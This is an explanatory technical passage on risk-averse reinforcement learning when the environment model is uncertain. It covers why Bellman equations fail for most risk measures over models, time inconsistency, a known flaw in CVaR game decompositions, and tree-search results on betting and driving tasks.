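These experiments appear to have no published replication. Eriksson's thesis restates both algorithms and refers to the 2020 paper for results. The closest to an independent check is *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* by Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2020), which cites the 2019 preprint. Their agent maximises the expected return averaged over the belief while keeping the epistemic certainty equivalent at or above a minimum. They compute this certainty equivalent with β = −0.9 in the sign convention used here.

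Their clearest test is cart-pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The physics is deterministic, but the agent is unsure of the model. A chance-averse agent had returns as variable as the risk-neutral agent's. The model-averse agent cut the variance by more than half while keeping its expected return close to the risk-neutral level. This fits the theory, since an agent that penalises only chance has nothing to penalise in a deterministic world. In an inventory problem with both kinds of uncertainty, the two risk-averse agents performed similarly, though the model-averse agent had a slightly higher mean return and lower variance. These results, too, are reported in plots without tables.

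Their third test is harder to interpret. The agent chooses among three assets, and the risk-neutral version chooses one with an average return of 4 and a standard deviation of 6. The model-averse version chooses an asset that averages 3 and never returns less than 1. If the agent knew these distributions, the epistemic objective would be higher for the first asset, because its mean is higher and its spread comes only from chance. But the agent learns from samples, so it is less sure of a volatile asset's mean, and that uncertainty could justify the switch. The switch would also occur if noisy rollouts had added chance variation to the risk measure.

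A more recent driving experiment uses a different method but also bears on whether aversion to chance outcomes is enough when the model itself is uncertain. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a shortcut carries a 13.5% risk of a crash, and the agents must estimate that risk from a limited number of observations. A risk-averse agent that planned with its single best estimate still took the shortcut when it had 67 observations or fewer, and reliably avoided it only with 167 or more. An agent that planned with a set of plausible models took the detour at every sample size.

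## Why step-by-step planning fails for most of these objectives

The backward-induction planner that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested is only an approximation, because it keeps the belief fixed while it plans. For most attitudes to model uncertainty, the epistemic objective has no exact Bellman equation, at least not one that uses only the states of the environment. By contrast, exponential utility allows exact backward planning when the dynamics are known.

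### One number per state

Dynamic programming stores one number for each state, the value of everything still to come. This works only if that value doesn't depend on how the agent reached the state. When the dynamics are unknown, the path the agent took is evidence about them. A taxi driver who has gone down a side street twice without meeting a jam should give more weight to models in which the street is usually clear than a driver arriving there for the first time, even though both are in the same place.

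Benyamine and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has two states, Start and End, and a single action, so the only task is to compute a value. Each step from Start gives a reward of 1. The agent then stays in Start with probability X or moves to End, where it remains and receives no further reward. X is unknown and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 1/2.

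If the agent knew X, Start would be worth 1 + X/2 + (X/2)² + …, or 1/(1 − X/2). The average over the belief is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{dx}{1 - x/2} = 2 \log 2 \approx 1.386$$

If a Bellman equation held here, substituting 1.386 into its right-hand side would give 1.386 back. The average chance of staying is 1/2, so the one-step calculation gives 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.386 = 1.347, which is too low.

The calculation leaves out what the agent learns by staying. An agent still in Start after one step has evidence that X is high. By Bayes' rule, its average estimate of X rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and Start is now worth 8 log 2 − 4, or about 1.545. Using this as the future value, the one-step calculation gives the correct result, 1 + ¼ × 1.545 = 1.386. Start is therefore worth 1.386 on arrival and 1.545 one step later, so no single value for Start is correct at both times.

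### Dynamics drawn once or redrawn at every step

In this example, X keeps the same value throughout the episode. Benyamine and colleagues compare this with a case where the environment draws a new X at every step, so the agent learns nothing about the next step from having stayed in Start.

| Steps taken | Chance of still being in Start, X drawn once | Chance, X redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
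| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1/1024 |

If the dynamics are redrawn at every step, Start is worth 1.333, which does solve the one-step equation V = 1 + V/4. The mean MDP gives the same value, so it is exactly right for a risk-neutral planner in this case. In most learning problems the dynamics are not redrawn at every step, because an agent can only learn about something that stays the same for a while.

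The distinction doesn't matter to an agent that plans for the worst case or the best case. In the worst case, X is 0, its lowest possible value, and Start is worth 1. The one-step calculation gives the same answer: 1 + ½ × 0 × 1 = 1. In the best case, X is 1 and Start is worth 2, which also matches: 1 + ½ × 1 × 2 = 2. Staying in Start doesn't change the worst case, because it never rules out values of X close to 0.

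### Which attitudes to model uncertainty fit a Bellman equation

Benyamine and colleagues prove that these two extremes are almost the only risk attitudes for which step-by-step planning works. It works when applying a risk measure ρ at every step of a Bellman equation gives the same value as applying ρ to a policy's expected returns under the possible models.

The theorem covers discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. The belief must treat the unknown transition probabilities of different states as independent, and if two models are possible, every mixture of them must be possible too. The risk measure must depend only on how likely each value is (law-invariance), must never rank a policy lower if it does at least as well under every model (monotonicity), and must not be constant. If the Bellman equation is to hold for every such problem, then:

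- when the dynamics are drawn once, ρ must be the worst case or the best case;
- when they are redrawn at every step, ρ can also be the average.

The result is the same whether the equation evaluates a fixed policy or finds the best one. Benyamine and colleagues also consider replacing monotonicity with a continuity condition, under which a small change in the belief can change ρ only a little. This excludes the worst and best cases, since a model with a tiny probability can determine either. Only the average then works for dynamics that are redrawn, and no ρ works for dynamics drawn once.

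The independence condition is needed even for the worst case. The coin toss between UNKNOWN and its opposite, MIRROR, has an expected return of 6 under both models, so its worst case is 6. A Bellman equation would give UNKNOWN and MIRROR values of 0, each under a different model, and would therefore give the coin toss a value of 0.

Even if the theorem rules out step-by-step planning for a risk measure in general, such planning may still work in a particular problem. In the example with Start and End, the value increases with X, so the 5% quantile of the value is the value at the 5% quantile of X. That value is 1/(1 − 0.025), or about 1.026, and it solves a Bellman equation built from quantiles.

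### How the proof excludes exponential utility and CVaR

The proof uses a problem with seven states and, again, one action. From the starting state, the agent goes left with probability Z and right otherwise. The later transitions are set up so that the expected return is X on the left and Y on the right, where X, Y and Z are unknown and independent. A Bellman equation replaces X by ρ(X) and Y by ρ(Y) before it deals with the first step, so it gives the right value only if

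$$\rho\big(\gamma(ZX + (1-Z)Y)\big) = \rho\big(\gamma(Z\rho(X) + (1-Z)\rho(Y))\big)$$

Benyamine and colleagues first show that ρ(c) = c for every constant c. Setting Z = 1 then gives ρ(γX) = γρ(X), so scaling X by any positive constant must scale ρ(X) by the same constant. Setting Z = ½ leads to ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) for independent X and Y.

Exponential utility satisfies the addition rule but fails the scaling rule. At β = −0.2, an even chance of 0 or 12 is worth 3.03, but an even chance of 0 or 24 is worth 3.42 instead of 6.06. CVaR satisfies the scaling rule but fails the addition rule. For an even chance of 0 or 12, the worst half of outcomes averages 0. For the sum of two independent chances of this kind, the addition rule requires 0 + 0 = 0, but the worst half is an equal mix of 0 and 12, which averages 6.

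Benyamine and colleagues identify the remaining measures using a 2024 theorem by Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz. Under this theorem, any monotone, law-invariant measure that satisfies the addition rule and leaves sure values unchanged is a weighted average of certainty equivalents for different β, including the limits at plus and minus infinity. Multiplying the outcomes by a positive constant has the same effect as multiplying β by it, which leaves only minus infinity, 0 and plus infinity unchanged. The remaining measures are therefore weighted averages of the minimum, the mean and the maximum.

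Setting Y = 0 in the equation shows that ρ(ZX) must equal ρ(Z)ρ(X) for independent nonnegative quantities. Half the minimum plus half the mean does not satisfy this condition. If X and Z are each uniform between 1 and 3, this measure gives each a value of 1.5, but their product has a minimum of 1 and a mean of 4, so its value is 2.5 instead of 2.25. The same argument rules out every mixture that puts positive weight on both the minimum and the mean. The example with Start and End then rules out the mean when the dynamics are drawn only once.

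In the seven-state problem, the agent never returns to a state with unknown transitions, so it doesn't matter whether the environment redraws the dynamics. Step-by-step planning with exponential utility or CVaR therefore fails for a reason unrelated to learning. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two rooms the agent enters, and each room has its own independent version of UNKNOWN. The two risks partly cancel in the expected return, which is 0, 6 or 12 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. Its epistemic value at β = −0.2 is 4.30. A planner that works room by room applies the full penalty before averaging, so it values each room, and therefore the coin toss, at 3.03.

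### How hard the problems are

A problem without a Bellman equation might still be easy to solve by some other method, but several of these objectives have separate hardness results. Benyamine and colleagues credit Le Tallec (2007) with a proof that maximising the plain average over just two equally likely models is NP-hard if the dynamics are drawn once. They credit Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch (2019) with the same result for discounted problems.

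| Criterion applied across models | Bellman equation, drawn once | Bellman equation, redrawn | Difficulty, drawn once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst or best case | Yes | Yes | Polynomial time |
| Average | No | Yes | NP-hard |
| Percentile | No | No | NP-hard |
| CVaR | No | No | Unknown |
| Exponential utility | No | No | Unknown |

The entry for the worst and best cases assumes a fixed discount factor and independent uncertainty in each state. Optimizing the average is already hard, so risk aversion is not the main source of the difficulty. An efficient exact method for exponential utility is also unlikely, because it would have to work for values of β so close to zero that the objective is practically the average.

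### Adding the belief to the state

A Bayes-adaptive MDP gets round the problem for a risk-neutral agent by storing a separate value for every combination of state and belief. In the example with Start and End, it has one entry for 1.386 and another for 1.545. The same step works for the exponential utility of the total return. Without discounting, and with known rewards,

$$V_h(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, e^{\beta V_{h+1}(s',b')} \Big]$$

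where b′ is the updated belief. The objective is a single average over models and chance together, so the planner can split it by next state, and Bayes' rule supplies the right belief for each branch.

Exponential utility needs only one weight per model, which combines the belief in that model with the utility of past rewards under it. Other utility functions need more information. Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a recursion exists for any continuous increasing utility if the agent tracks the joint distribution of the unknown parameter and the cost so far. The distribution must be joint because costs may depend on the parameter, in which case the agent doesn't know its exact total so far. They apply the method to someone selling a house without knowing how good the offers will be, and show that the seller should accept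 any offer above a threshold that depends on the current belief.

Planning with the agent's belief about the transition model added to the state is exact, but the number of possible beliefs grows very quickly with the length of the episode. It also works only for objectives that treat chance and model uncertainty alike, so it is not enough for an agent that is cautious only about model uncertainty.

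Suppose the agent has a 0.2 probability of reaching a room where it can choose SAFE or UNKNOWN, whichever model is true, and otherwise the episode ends with no reward. The table gives the epistemic values at β = −0.2 and the best probability of choosing UNKNOWN if the agent may randomise.

| When the agent evaluates the choice | SAFE | UNKNOWN | Best probability of UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it knows whether it will get in | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
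| Inside the room | 5.00 | 3.03 | 0.14 |

Getting in reveals nothing about the model, so the agent's belief is one half in both rows, but its preferred action differs. From outside, the agent first averages over the chance of getting in, which reduces the gap between the models from 12 to 2.4. With exponential utility, it is nearly risk-neutral towards a gap that small. The total-return agent prefers SAFE both from outside, by 0.68 to 0.48, and from inside, so its preference does not change when it gets in.

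*Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) describes a related difficulty for agents that apply a risk measure when part of the state is hidden. The agent's belief about the state also does not seem to contain everything the agent needs to make the best decision in that setting.

### Keeping to a plan

Economists call this conflict time inconsistency. Outside the room, the agent plans to choose UNKNOWN 70% of the time, but if it can reconsider inside, it chooses UNKNOWN only 14% of the time. Judged from outside, the revised policy is worth 1.03 and the original plan 1.07. The 2019 backward induction has the same problem, because it ranks the actions inside the room by their certainty equivalents there.

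Guan, Liang and Song (2022), in *The Continuous-Time Pre-Commitment KMM Problem in Incomplete Markets*, discuss three responses for an investor with smooth ambiguity aversion, whose objective has the same form as the epistemic objective. The investor can commit to a plan at the outset, or can make each decision in anticipation of later ones, as in a game between present and future selves, though such a game may have more than one solution. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed the third response in 2009, which is to apply ambiguity aversion afresh at every step. This makes the choices consistent but changes the objective, and researchers usually have to solve the new problem numerically.

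Guan and colleagues have the investor commit to a rule that still responds to prices as they come in. In their examples with a simple stock market, an ambiguity-averse investor gives up some wealth if the market turns out to be ordinary but gains more if its average return is far from what the investor expected.

For the epistemic objective, Bäuerle and Rieder show in their 2019 paper how to compute such a plan. In terms of returns, it solves

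$$\min_q \Big\{ \max_\pi \sum_m q(m)\, J_m(\pi) + \frac{1}{|\beta|}\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, b) \Big\}$$

For any prior q, the inner maximisation is an ordinary Bayes-adaptive problem, because the penalty doesn't depend on the policy. The planner solves it for different values of q and looks for the one that gives the lowest total. The agent then starts from that prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and never tilts it again, so its later choices fit the plan.

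In the room example, the search ends at a probability of 7/12 for the bad model. At that prior, SAFE and UNKNOWN are both worth 5 once the agent is inside, so the prior doesn't determine how often to choose each, and the agent must also remember the 70% mixing probability. The method requires repeatedly solving a problem that is hard to solve even once. The agent must also act on a belief it doesn't hold and pass up a choice it would prefer if it judged the situation afresh.

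### Applying the risk measure at every step

A nested risk measure avoids the inconsistency by defining the objective through the Bellman equation. Song, Wang and Zhou, in *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, use

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \rho^{\alpha} \Big( \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big) \Big]$$

where p is uncertain and ρ<sup>α</sup> is the α-quantile over the agent's Dirichlet belief about it. Low quantiles make the agent cautious about actions it has rarely tried, and high ones act as a bonus for exploring them. The equation has a unique solution, which value iteration finds, and a stationary policy that takes one fixed action in each state is optimal for it.

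This does not contradict the theorem by Benyamine and colleagues, because V is generally not the α-quantile of the policy's expected return. V is the value for an agent that assumes the dynamics are redrawn at every step and that each draw is poor. The planner also holds the belief fixed, so it does not account for what the agent could learn along the way. The agent's later choices match the plan until new data change the belief.

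Song and colleagues do prove a connection with the quantile of the whole return, which is the percentile criterion. Let S be the number of states and solve the nested equation with the stricter level

$$\bar\alpha = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/S}$$

For any fixed policy, the true value is then at least the nested value in every state with probability at least 1 − α. The formula makes sense because the beliefs about different states are independent. If each state has probability 1 − ᾱ of being no worse than its quantile, all S states are no worse than their quantiles with probability (1 − ᾱ)<sup>S</sup>, which equals 1 − α.

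The guarantee is useful because the percentile criterion is hard to optimise even with independent Dirichlet beliefs, as Song and colleagues note. But the bound can be very loose. For α = 0.05, ᾱ is 0.025 with two states, 0.005 with ten and 0.0005 with a hundred.

Suppose the agent enters one of ten rooms at random. Each room gives a reward of 12 with its own unknown probability, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The problem has 13 states: the ten rooms, a starting state, a winning state and an end state.

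| Criterion | Value |
|---|---|
| Average over the belief | 6.0 |
| 5% quantile of the expected return | 4.2 |
| Nested quantile, α = 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Nested quantile with the guarantee, ᾱ = 0.004 | 0.05 |

The agent can be 95% sure that its expected return is at least 4.2, because ten independent rooms are unlikely to all be bad. The guaranteed lower bound of 0.05 is also correct, but a planner that relied on it would choose a certain reward of 0.1 over entering the rooms.

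More data reduce the pessimism. For a fixed policy, Song and colleagues show that the quantile shifts the estimated value of the next state by about z<sub>α</sub> times that value's standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of visits. z<sub>α</sub> is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is −1.645 for α = 0.05. If the next state is worth 0 or 12 with equal probability, the standard deviation is 6, so the shift is about −1.0 after 100 visits and −0.5 after 400. The Bellman equation adds up these shifts over all future steps, so the total can be much larger when γ is close to 1.

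The nested value is easy to compute, but it can't be interpreted as a probability or an average of anything the agent will experience. Benyamine and colleagues also point out that it can depend on the order in which rewards arrive, as the nested version of exponential utility did for the two tickets with the same payoff and different draw dates. A user who wants to be 95% sure of some return can't find the right α without evaluating the resulting policy separately.

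### Improving the policy directly

Gradient ascent, which Eriksson and Dimitrakakis used for their second algorithm, needs no Bellman equation across models. Its main advantage over nesting is that it keeps the objective exactly as the user stated it.

The learned policy depends on where the simulated episodes start. In the room example, an agent trained on episodes that start outside the room chooses UNKNOWN 70% of the time, compared with 14% when the episodes start inside. Gradient ascent therefore produces a plan made from the starting point, and an agent that retrains mid-episode may abandon it.

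Benyamine and colleagues warn that the best policy may have to depend on the history. This is a problem if the neural network's only input is the current state. When the agent chooses twice between UNKNOWN and LOTTERY, a policy that cannot use the first outcome has an expected return of 12, however it mixes the two options, while a policy that can use it can reach 15. Adding the history or the belief to the network's input removes this limit but makes the policy harder to train.

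Gradient ascent does not remove the hardness either. It may stop at a policy that no small change can improve, even though a very different policy would be better, and in a large problem there is usually no exact solution to compare it with.

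## Planning against model uncertainty and chance together

Someone who cares about a single episode has little reason to treat chance and model uncertainty differently, and the worst episodes often involve both. Suppose the taxi's route through the centre normally takes 20 minutes. Traffic is heavy on one day in five, with no way to know in advance which days. On a heavy day, there is a one-in-four chance that a run of red lights will lengthen the journey to 80 minutes. A detour always takes 40 minutes.

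The route through the centre averages only 35 minutes, even on a heavy day. A planner that compares average journey times under each model therefore prefers it to the detour, even when planning for the worst model, although one passenger in twenty has an 80-minute journey.

Rigter and colleagues maximise the CVaR of the return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, where the worst fraction α of episodes reflects both model uncertainty and chance. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR only over models, after averaging over the chance outcomes within each model.

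### One budget for the belief and the transitions

CVaR over models has a form in which an opponent may make any model up to 1/α times as likely. Rigter and colleagues extend this to the whole return. Their adversary can multiply the belief in model m by a factor δ(m) and the probability of each transition under that model by a factor ξ<sub>m</sub>, provided that all probabilities still sum to 1. For a fixed policy,

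$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \min_{\delta,\,\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta,\xi}[X] \quad \text{such that} \quad \delta(m)\, \xi_m^{(1)}\, \xi_m^{(2)} \cdots \xi_m^{(H)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

for every model m and every possible history of H steps. The limit applies to the product, so whatever the adversary spends on making a bad model likely, it cannot spend again on bad luck within that model.

In the taxi example, making heavy traffic certain means multiplying its probability by 5, and making the red lights certain on a heavy day means multiplying theirs by 4. The adversary's objective is to lengthen the journey, so it uses its budget on these two events.

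| α | Budget 1/α | Factors for traffic and lights | Chance of an 80-minute journey | Average time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 | 5% | 23 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 × 1 or 1.25 × 4 | 25% | 35 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 × 2 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 5 × 4 | 100% | 80 |

At α = 0.2, it makes no difference whether the adversary uses most of its budget on the traffic or on the lights. A planner with this α still drives through the centre, but one with α = 0.1 takes the detour.

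The formula is exact only if the factors can depend on the whole history. Rigter and colleagues write them as functions of the current state, action and next state, which is too restrictive when different histories lead to the same state.

### An error in the step from evaluating to planning

To find a good policy, Rigter and colleagues turn the formula into a game. They add a number y to the state, which starts at α and keeps track of the remaining budget, 1/y. After each action of the agent, the adversary picks a factor ξ(s′) between 0 and 1/y for every next state s′, and y becomes yξ(s′):

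$$V(s,b,y) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} \xi(s')\, P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V\big(s', b', y\,\xi(s')\big) \Big]$$

With α = 0.05, for example, a factor of 5 raises y to 0.25 and leaves a factor of 4.

Solving this game is not guaranteed to give the highest achievable CVaR, although Rigter and colleagues state that it does. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed the error in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. They list the 2021 method among several with the same flaw, which goes back to a 2015 algorithm for known dynamics. The formula for a fixed policy is still correct.

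In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and a fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms. In the first, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. The second room gives a reward of 10. The worst half of the agent's outcomes averages 0 if it takes the sure 0 and −14 if it gambles. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the game has a value of 4.

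The game overestimates what the agent can achieve because the agent can see y, and so knows how much of its budget the adversary has used. If the adversary has used its whole budget to send the agent to the first room, the agent can gamble safely, with an expected return of 40. If the adversary has used little, the agent takes the sure 0. The adversary does best by raising the first room's probability to 0.6, which gives the game a value of 4. But the real environment has no adversary to observe, so the agent must choose one action for that room. At the 0.6 solution, both actions have equal value in the game, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of the gamble has a CVaR of −14.

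Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that this kind of recursion never underestimates the CVaR of the policy it returns, and characterise when it overestimates. They also show that researchers cannot, as they had hoped, solve the game once and read off the best policy for every α. In a problem with three actions, the best action in one state differs for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but y equals 0.5 on arrival in all three cases. A policy that depends only on the state and y therefore cannot choose the best action for all three levels.

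A sound alternative uses a different expression for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_z \Big\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - X,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

For a fixed threshold z, maximising this objective is ordinary expected-utility planning with a kinked utility function. Each unit of return below z lowers utility by 1/α, and returns above z add nothing. The planner includes the rewards so far and the belief in the state, solves the problem for each z, and keeps the best result. Hau and colleagues confirm that methods of this type avoid the flaw, but tracking past rewards again makes the problem larger.

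### Searching the game

Despite the flaw, the game can produce useful policies. Rigter and colleagues tested theirs by simulating real episodes instead of relying on the game's value. Solving the game exactly is impractical because the number of histories grows exponentially and the adversary has infinitely many moves, so they use Monte Carlo tree search.

The tree has three kinds of nodes. A simulation starts at an agent node, where the agent picks the action with the highest value of

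$$\hat{Q} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

where Q̂ is the average return of earlier simulations through that action, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the search has tried the action, and c is 2. The second term grows for neglected actions, so the search keeps coming back to them. At the adversary node that follows, the adversary subtracts the same term and picks the move with the lowest result. A chance node then draws the next state from the distorted probabilities and updates the belief. When the simulation leaves the tree, a simple policy plays to the end, and the search adds the resulting return to the averages along the path.

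An adversary node starts with one random move and gains new ones slowly, reaching four after 1,000 visits and eleven after 100,000. With so few moves, each has to be a good candidate. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the moves tried so far, which gives an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ for every untried move. It then adds the untried move with the lowest μ − 2σ. This selects moves that look damaging for the agent or whose effects are uncertain.

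Choosing the adversary's moves this way made a clear difference at α = 0.03. When Rigter and colleagues chose them at random instead and doubled the number of simulations, the worst-3% average in their driving task fell from 23.51 to 16.06, while the mean return rose from 29.56 to 36.92. A weak adversary misses the worst cases, so the agent plans with less caution than the user asked for. At α = 0.2 the differences were much smaller.

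The agent runs 100,000 simulations before its first decision and 25,000 before each later one. The search must also compute the belief at every chance node, because the adversary's limits depend on the exact predicted probabilities. The 2021 method therefore needs beliefs that are easy to update, such as Dirichlet beliefs. Risk-neutral planners can avoid computing the belief at every chance node by drawing one model at the start of each simulation.

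### The betting game

The agent starts with 10 units and can bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 of them in each of six rounds. A win adds the bet and a loss removes it, so the agent can finish with at most 70. It does not know its probability of winning, which is the same in every round. Its belief about that probability is a Beta distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet, with a count of 10/11 for winning and 1/11 for losing. The agent therefore gives itself a 91% chance of winning the first bet. But the counts add up to only 1, so a single loss cuts the predicted probability of winning the next bet to 45%.

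Rigter and colleagues ran each planner for 2,000 episodes, drawing a new probability of winning from the prior for each episode. The prior was therefore always correct, so the results do not show how the planners perform when it is wrong. The averaged-model planners in the table maximise CVaR in the mean MDP, which fixes the probability of winning at 10/11.

| Planner | Mean | Worst-fifth average | Worst-3% average |
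|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral tree search | 59.36 | 17.07 | 0.00 |
| Tree search, α = 0.2 | 46.84 | 20.09 | 0.00 |
| Tree search, α = 0.03 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.98 |
| Averaged model, α = 0.2 | 39.86 | 19.33 | 0.00 |
| Averaged model, α = 0.03 | 15.72 | 10.45 | 0.00 |

The α = 0.03 planner with the full belief hardly bets and keeps its 10 units. The averaged-model planner with the same α does bet, and loses everything in the worst 3% of episodes. Not playing at all would have scored 10. Rigter and colleagues explain that averaging the model makes repeated losses look too unlikely:

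| Losses in a row | Probability, averaged model | Probability, full belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 0.00006% | 1.9% |

The full belief and the averaged model give the same odds for the first bet, but their predictions differ more with each loss. Under the full belief, a first loss suggests that the game is a bad one, which makes further losses more likely. In the averaged model, a loss doesn't change the odds of later losses.

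The difference matters because the adversary has a limited budget, about 33 at α = 0.03. Under the full belief, that is enough to force three losses in a row. In the averaged model, making a loss certain divides the remaining budget by 11, so after one forced loss the adversary can raise the probability of another to only 28%. The planner therefore assumes at least a 72% chance of winning back what it lost, although under the full belief that chance is 45% even without an adversary. This makes betting again after a loss look safe, which is probably why the planner went broke.

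At α = 0.2, the other CVaR methods performed about as well as the tree search. Value iteration on the full game had a worst-fifth average of 20.77, and a policy-gradient method that included the belief had 19.85, with standard errors of about 1. Rigter and colleagues describe the tree search as near-optimal, but value iteration has the flaw that Hau and colleagues found, so it is not a reliable upper limit. The threshold method could have supplied one because the money in this game already reflects past rewards, which leaves fewer than 6,000 combinations of round, wins, losses and money for each of 71 thresholds.

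At α = 0.2, the tree search also took less total computing time than value iteration only when used for fewer than about 110 episodes. It took 79 seconds per episode, while value iteration took 8,620 seconds once.

### The driving task

In the second test, a car drives across a road network and receives a reward of 80 for arriving, minus its travel time. Each stretch of road is fast, medium or slow. The belief for each of the four road types starts with counts of 1 for fast, 1 for medium and 0.4 for slow, so the predicted probability of a slow stretch is one in six.

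| Road type | Fast | Medium | Slow | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1 | 2 | 18 | 4.25 |
| Main road | 2 | 4 | 13 | 4.67 |
| Street | 4 | 5 | 11 | 5.58 |
| Lane | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.17 |

Highways are the fastest on average but have the worst delays. All stretches of one type share the same unknown probabilities, so delays cluster. After one slow stretch of highway, the predicted chance of another rises from 17% to 41% and the expected time per stretch from 4.25 to 8.29. That is longer than on a lane, so a car that adapts will then leave the highway if it can.

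| Planner | Mean | Worst-fifth average | Worst-3% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral tree search | 50.16 | 21.46 | 5.56 |
| Tree search, α = 0.2 | 38.33 | 27.76 | 18.91 |
| Tree search, α = 0.03 | 29.56 | 25.41 | 23.51 |
| Averaged model, α = 0.2 | 36.64 | 20.42 | 4.20 |
| Averaged model, α = 0.03 | 30.13 | 26.11 | 20.65 |
| Policy gradient, α = 0.2 | 49.67 | 24.70 | 10.05 |

At α = 0.2, planning on the averaged model lowered the mean return by 13.5, yet the average over the worst fifth of outcomes was no better than that of the planner that ignored risk. The averaged model gives three slow highway stretches in a row a probability of about 0.5%, while the full belief gives 3.7%.

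### The price of caution

The table compares each tree-search planner with the risk-neutral one. It shows the gain in average return over the worst fifth or worst 3% of outcomes, whichever the planner was optimizing, and the mean return lost per unit of gain.

| Task | Mean return given up | Gain in the worst cases | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, α = 0.2 | 12.52 (21%) | 3.02 | 4.1 |
| Betting, α = 0.03 | 49.36 (83%) | 9.98 | 4.9 |
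| Driving, α = 0.2 | 11.83 (24%) | 6.30 | 1.9 |
| Driving, α = 0.03 | 20.60 (41%) | 17.95 | 1.1 |

Caution lowers the average return more in the betting game because the only safe choice is not to bet, which gives up a gamble that is very favourable on average, while a cautious driver still arrives, but later. The smallest gain in the table, 3.02, is also the least certain, at about twice its standard error. The other three gains are far larger than their standard errors.

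The mean return lost to risk aversion depends on the algorithm as well as the task. In the driving task at α = 0.2, the policy-gradient method gained 3.24 in the worst fifth of episodes, and its mean return was 0.49 lower than the risk-neutral planner's, which is within the noise. The tree search gained another 3.06 in the worst fifth, but its mean return was 11.34 lower than the policy-gradient method's. A user might well prefer the policy-gradient result, although it scores lower on the stated objective. The policy-gradient method took about ten hours to train.

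The risk-neutral planner also falls slightly short of the risk-neutral optimum. In the driving task, the policy-gradient method with a different learning rate had a higher mean return than the planner, 51.78, even though it was maximising CVaR. Measured against the true optimum, caution therefore lowered the mean return by at least 1.6 more than the table shows.

### What later methods improved

Since 2021, researchers have made risk-averse planning faster and given it stronger guarantees, but usually by changing the objective. In *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) plan for agents that cannot fully observe the state. They represent the belief with weighted samples, which allows continuous states, actions and observations. Their agents plan for four seconds per move. In a pursuit game and a navigation task, their methods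 reduced the risk measure by 17% to 51% compared with risk-neutral versions.

They use nested CVaR, which gives the adversary a new budget at every step. The planner can then average the worst sampled values at each step instead of searching for adversary moves. But nested CVaR is much more pessimistic. At α = 0.2, the taxi's adversary would have a factor of 5 for the traffic and another 5 for the lights, enough to make the 80-minute journey certain, whereas the average under CVaR of the whole return was 35 minutes. Over ten steps, the total factor could reach almost ten million.

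Pariente and Indelman also prove error bounds for a simpler version of their search, but at their settings of α = 0.1 and ten steps, the bound contains a constant above 1.2 billion, so it is of little use for judging accuracy in practice. Their evaluation draws only five samples per step, so the worst tenth is just the single worst sample. They do not report average costs, so readers cannot tell how much caution raises them. In both tasks the agent knows the dynamics and is unsure only of the state, though unknown dynamics could in principle be part of the hidden state.

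*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger accuracy guarantee than the 2021 search. Its tree search stores a whole distribution of returns for each action, where the 2021 search stores only an average. Trinh and colleagues prove a bound on the expected error of the estimated value that shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of simulations, so four times as many simulations halve the bound. The 2021 paper guaranteed only that the search would eventually find a nearly optimal adversary move. Trinh and colleagues also use nested CVaR, and their planner does not maintain a belief over models.

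By contrast, Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, handle model uncertainty with a risk measure across models and chance with a convex loss function within each model. A user can therefore set the attitude to each kind of risk independently. This objective generally has no Bellman equation, so they use policy gradients and prove convergence to a policy that no small change can improve. The policy depends only on the current state, so it cannot adapt to new evidence about the model during an episode, but the agent can update its belief and replan between episodes.

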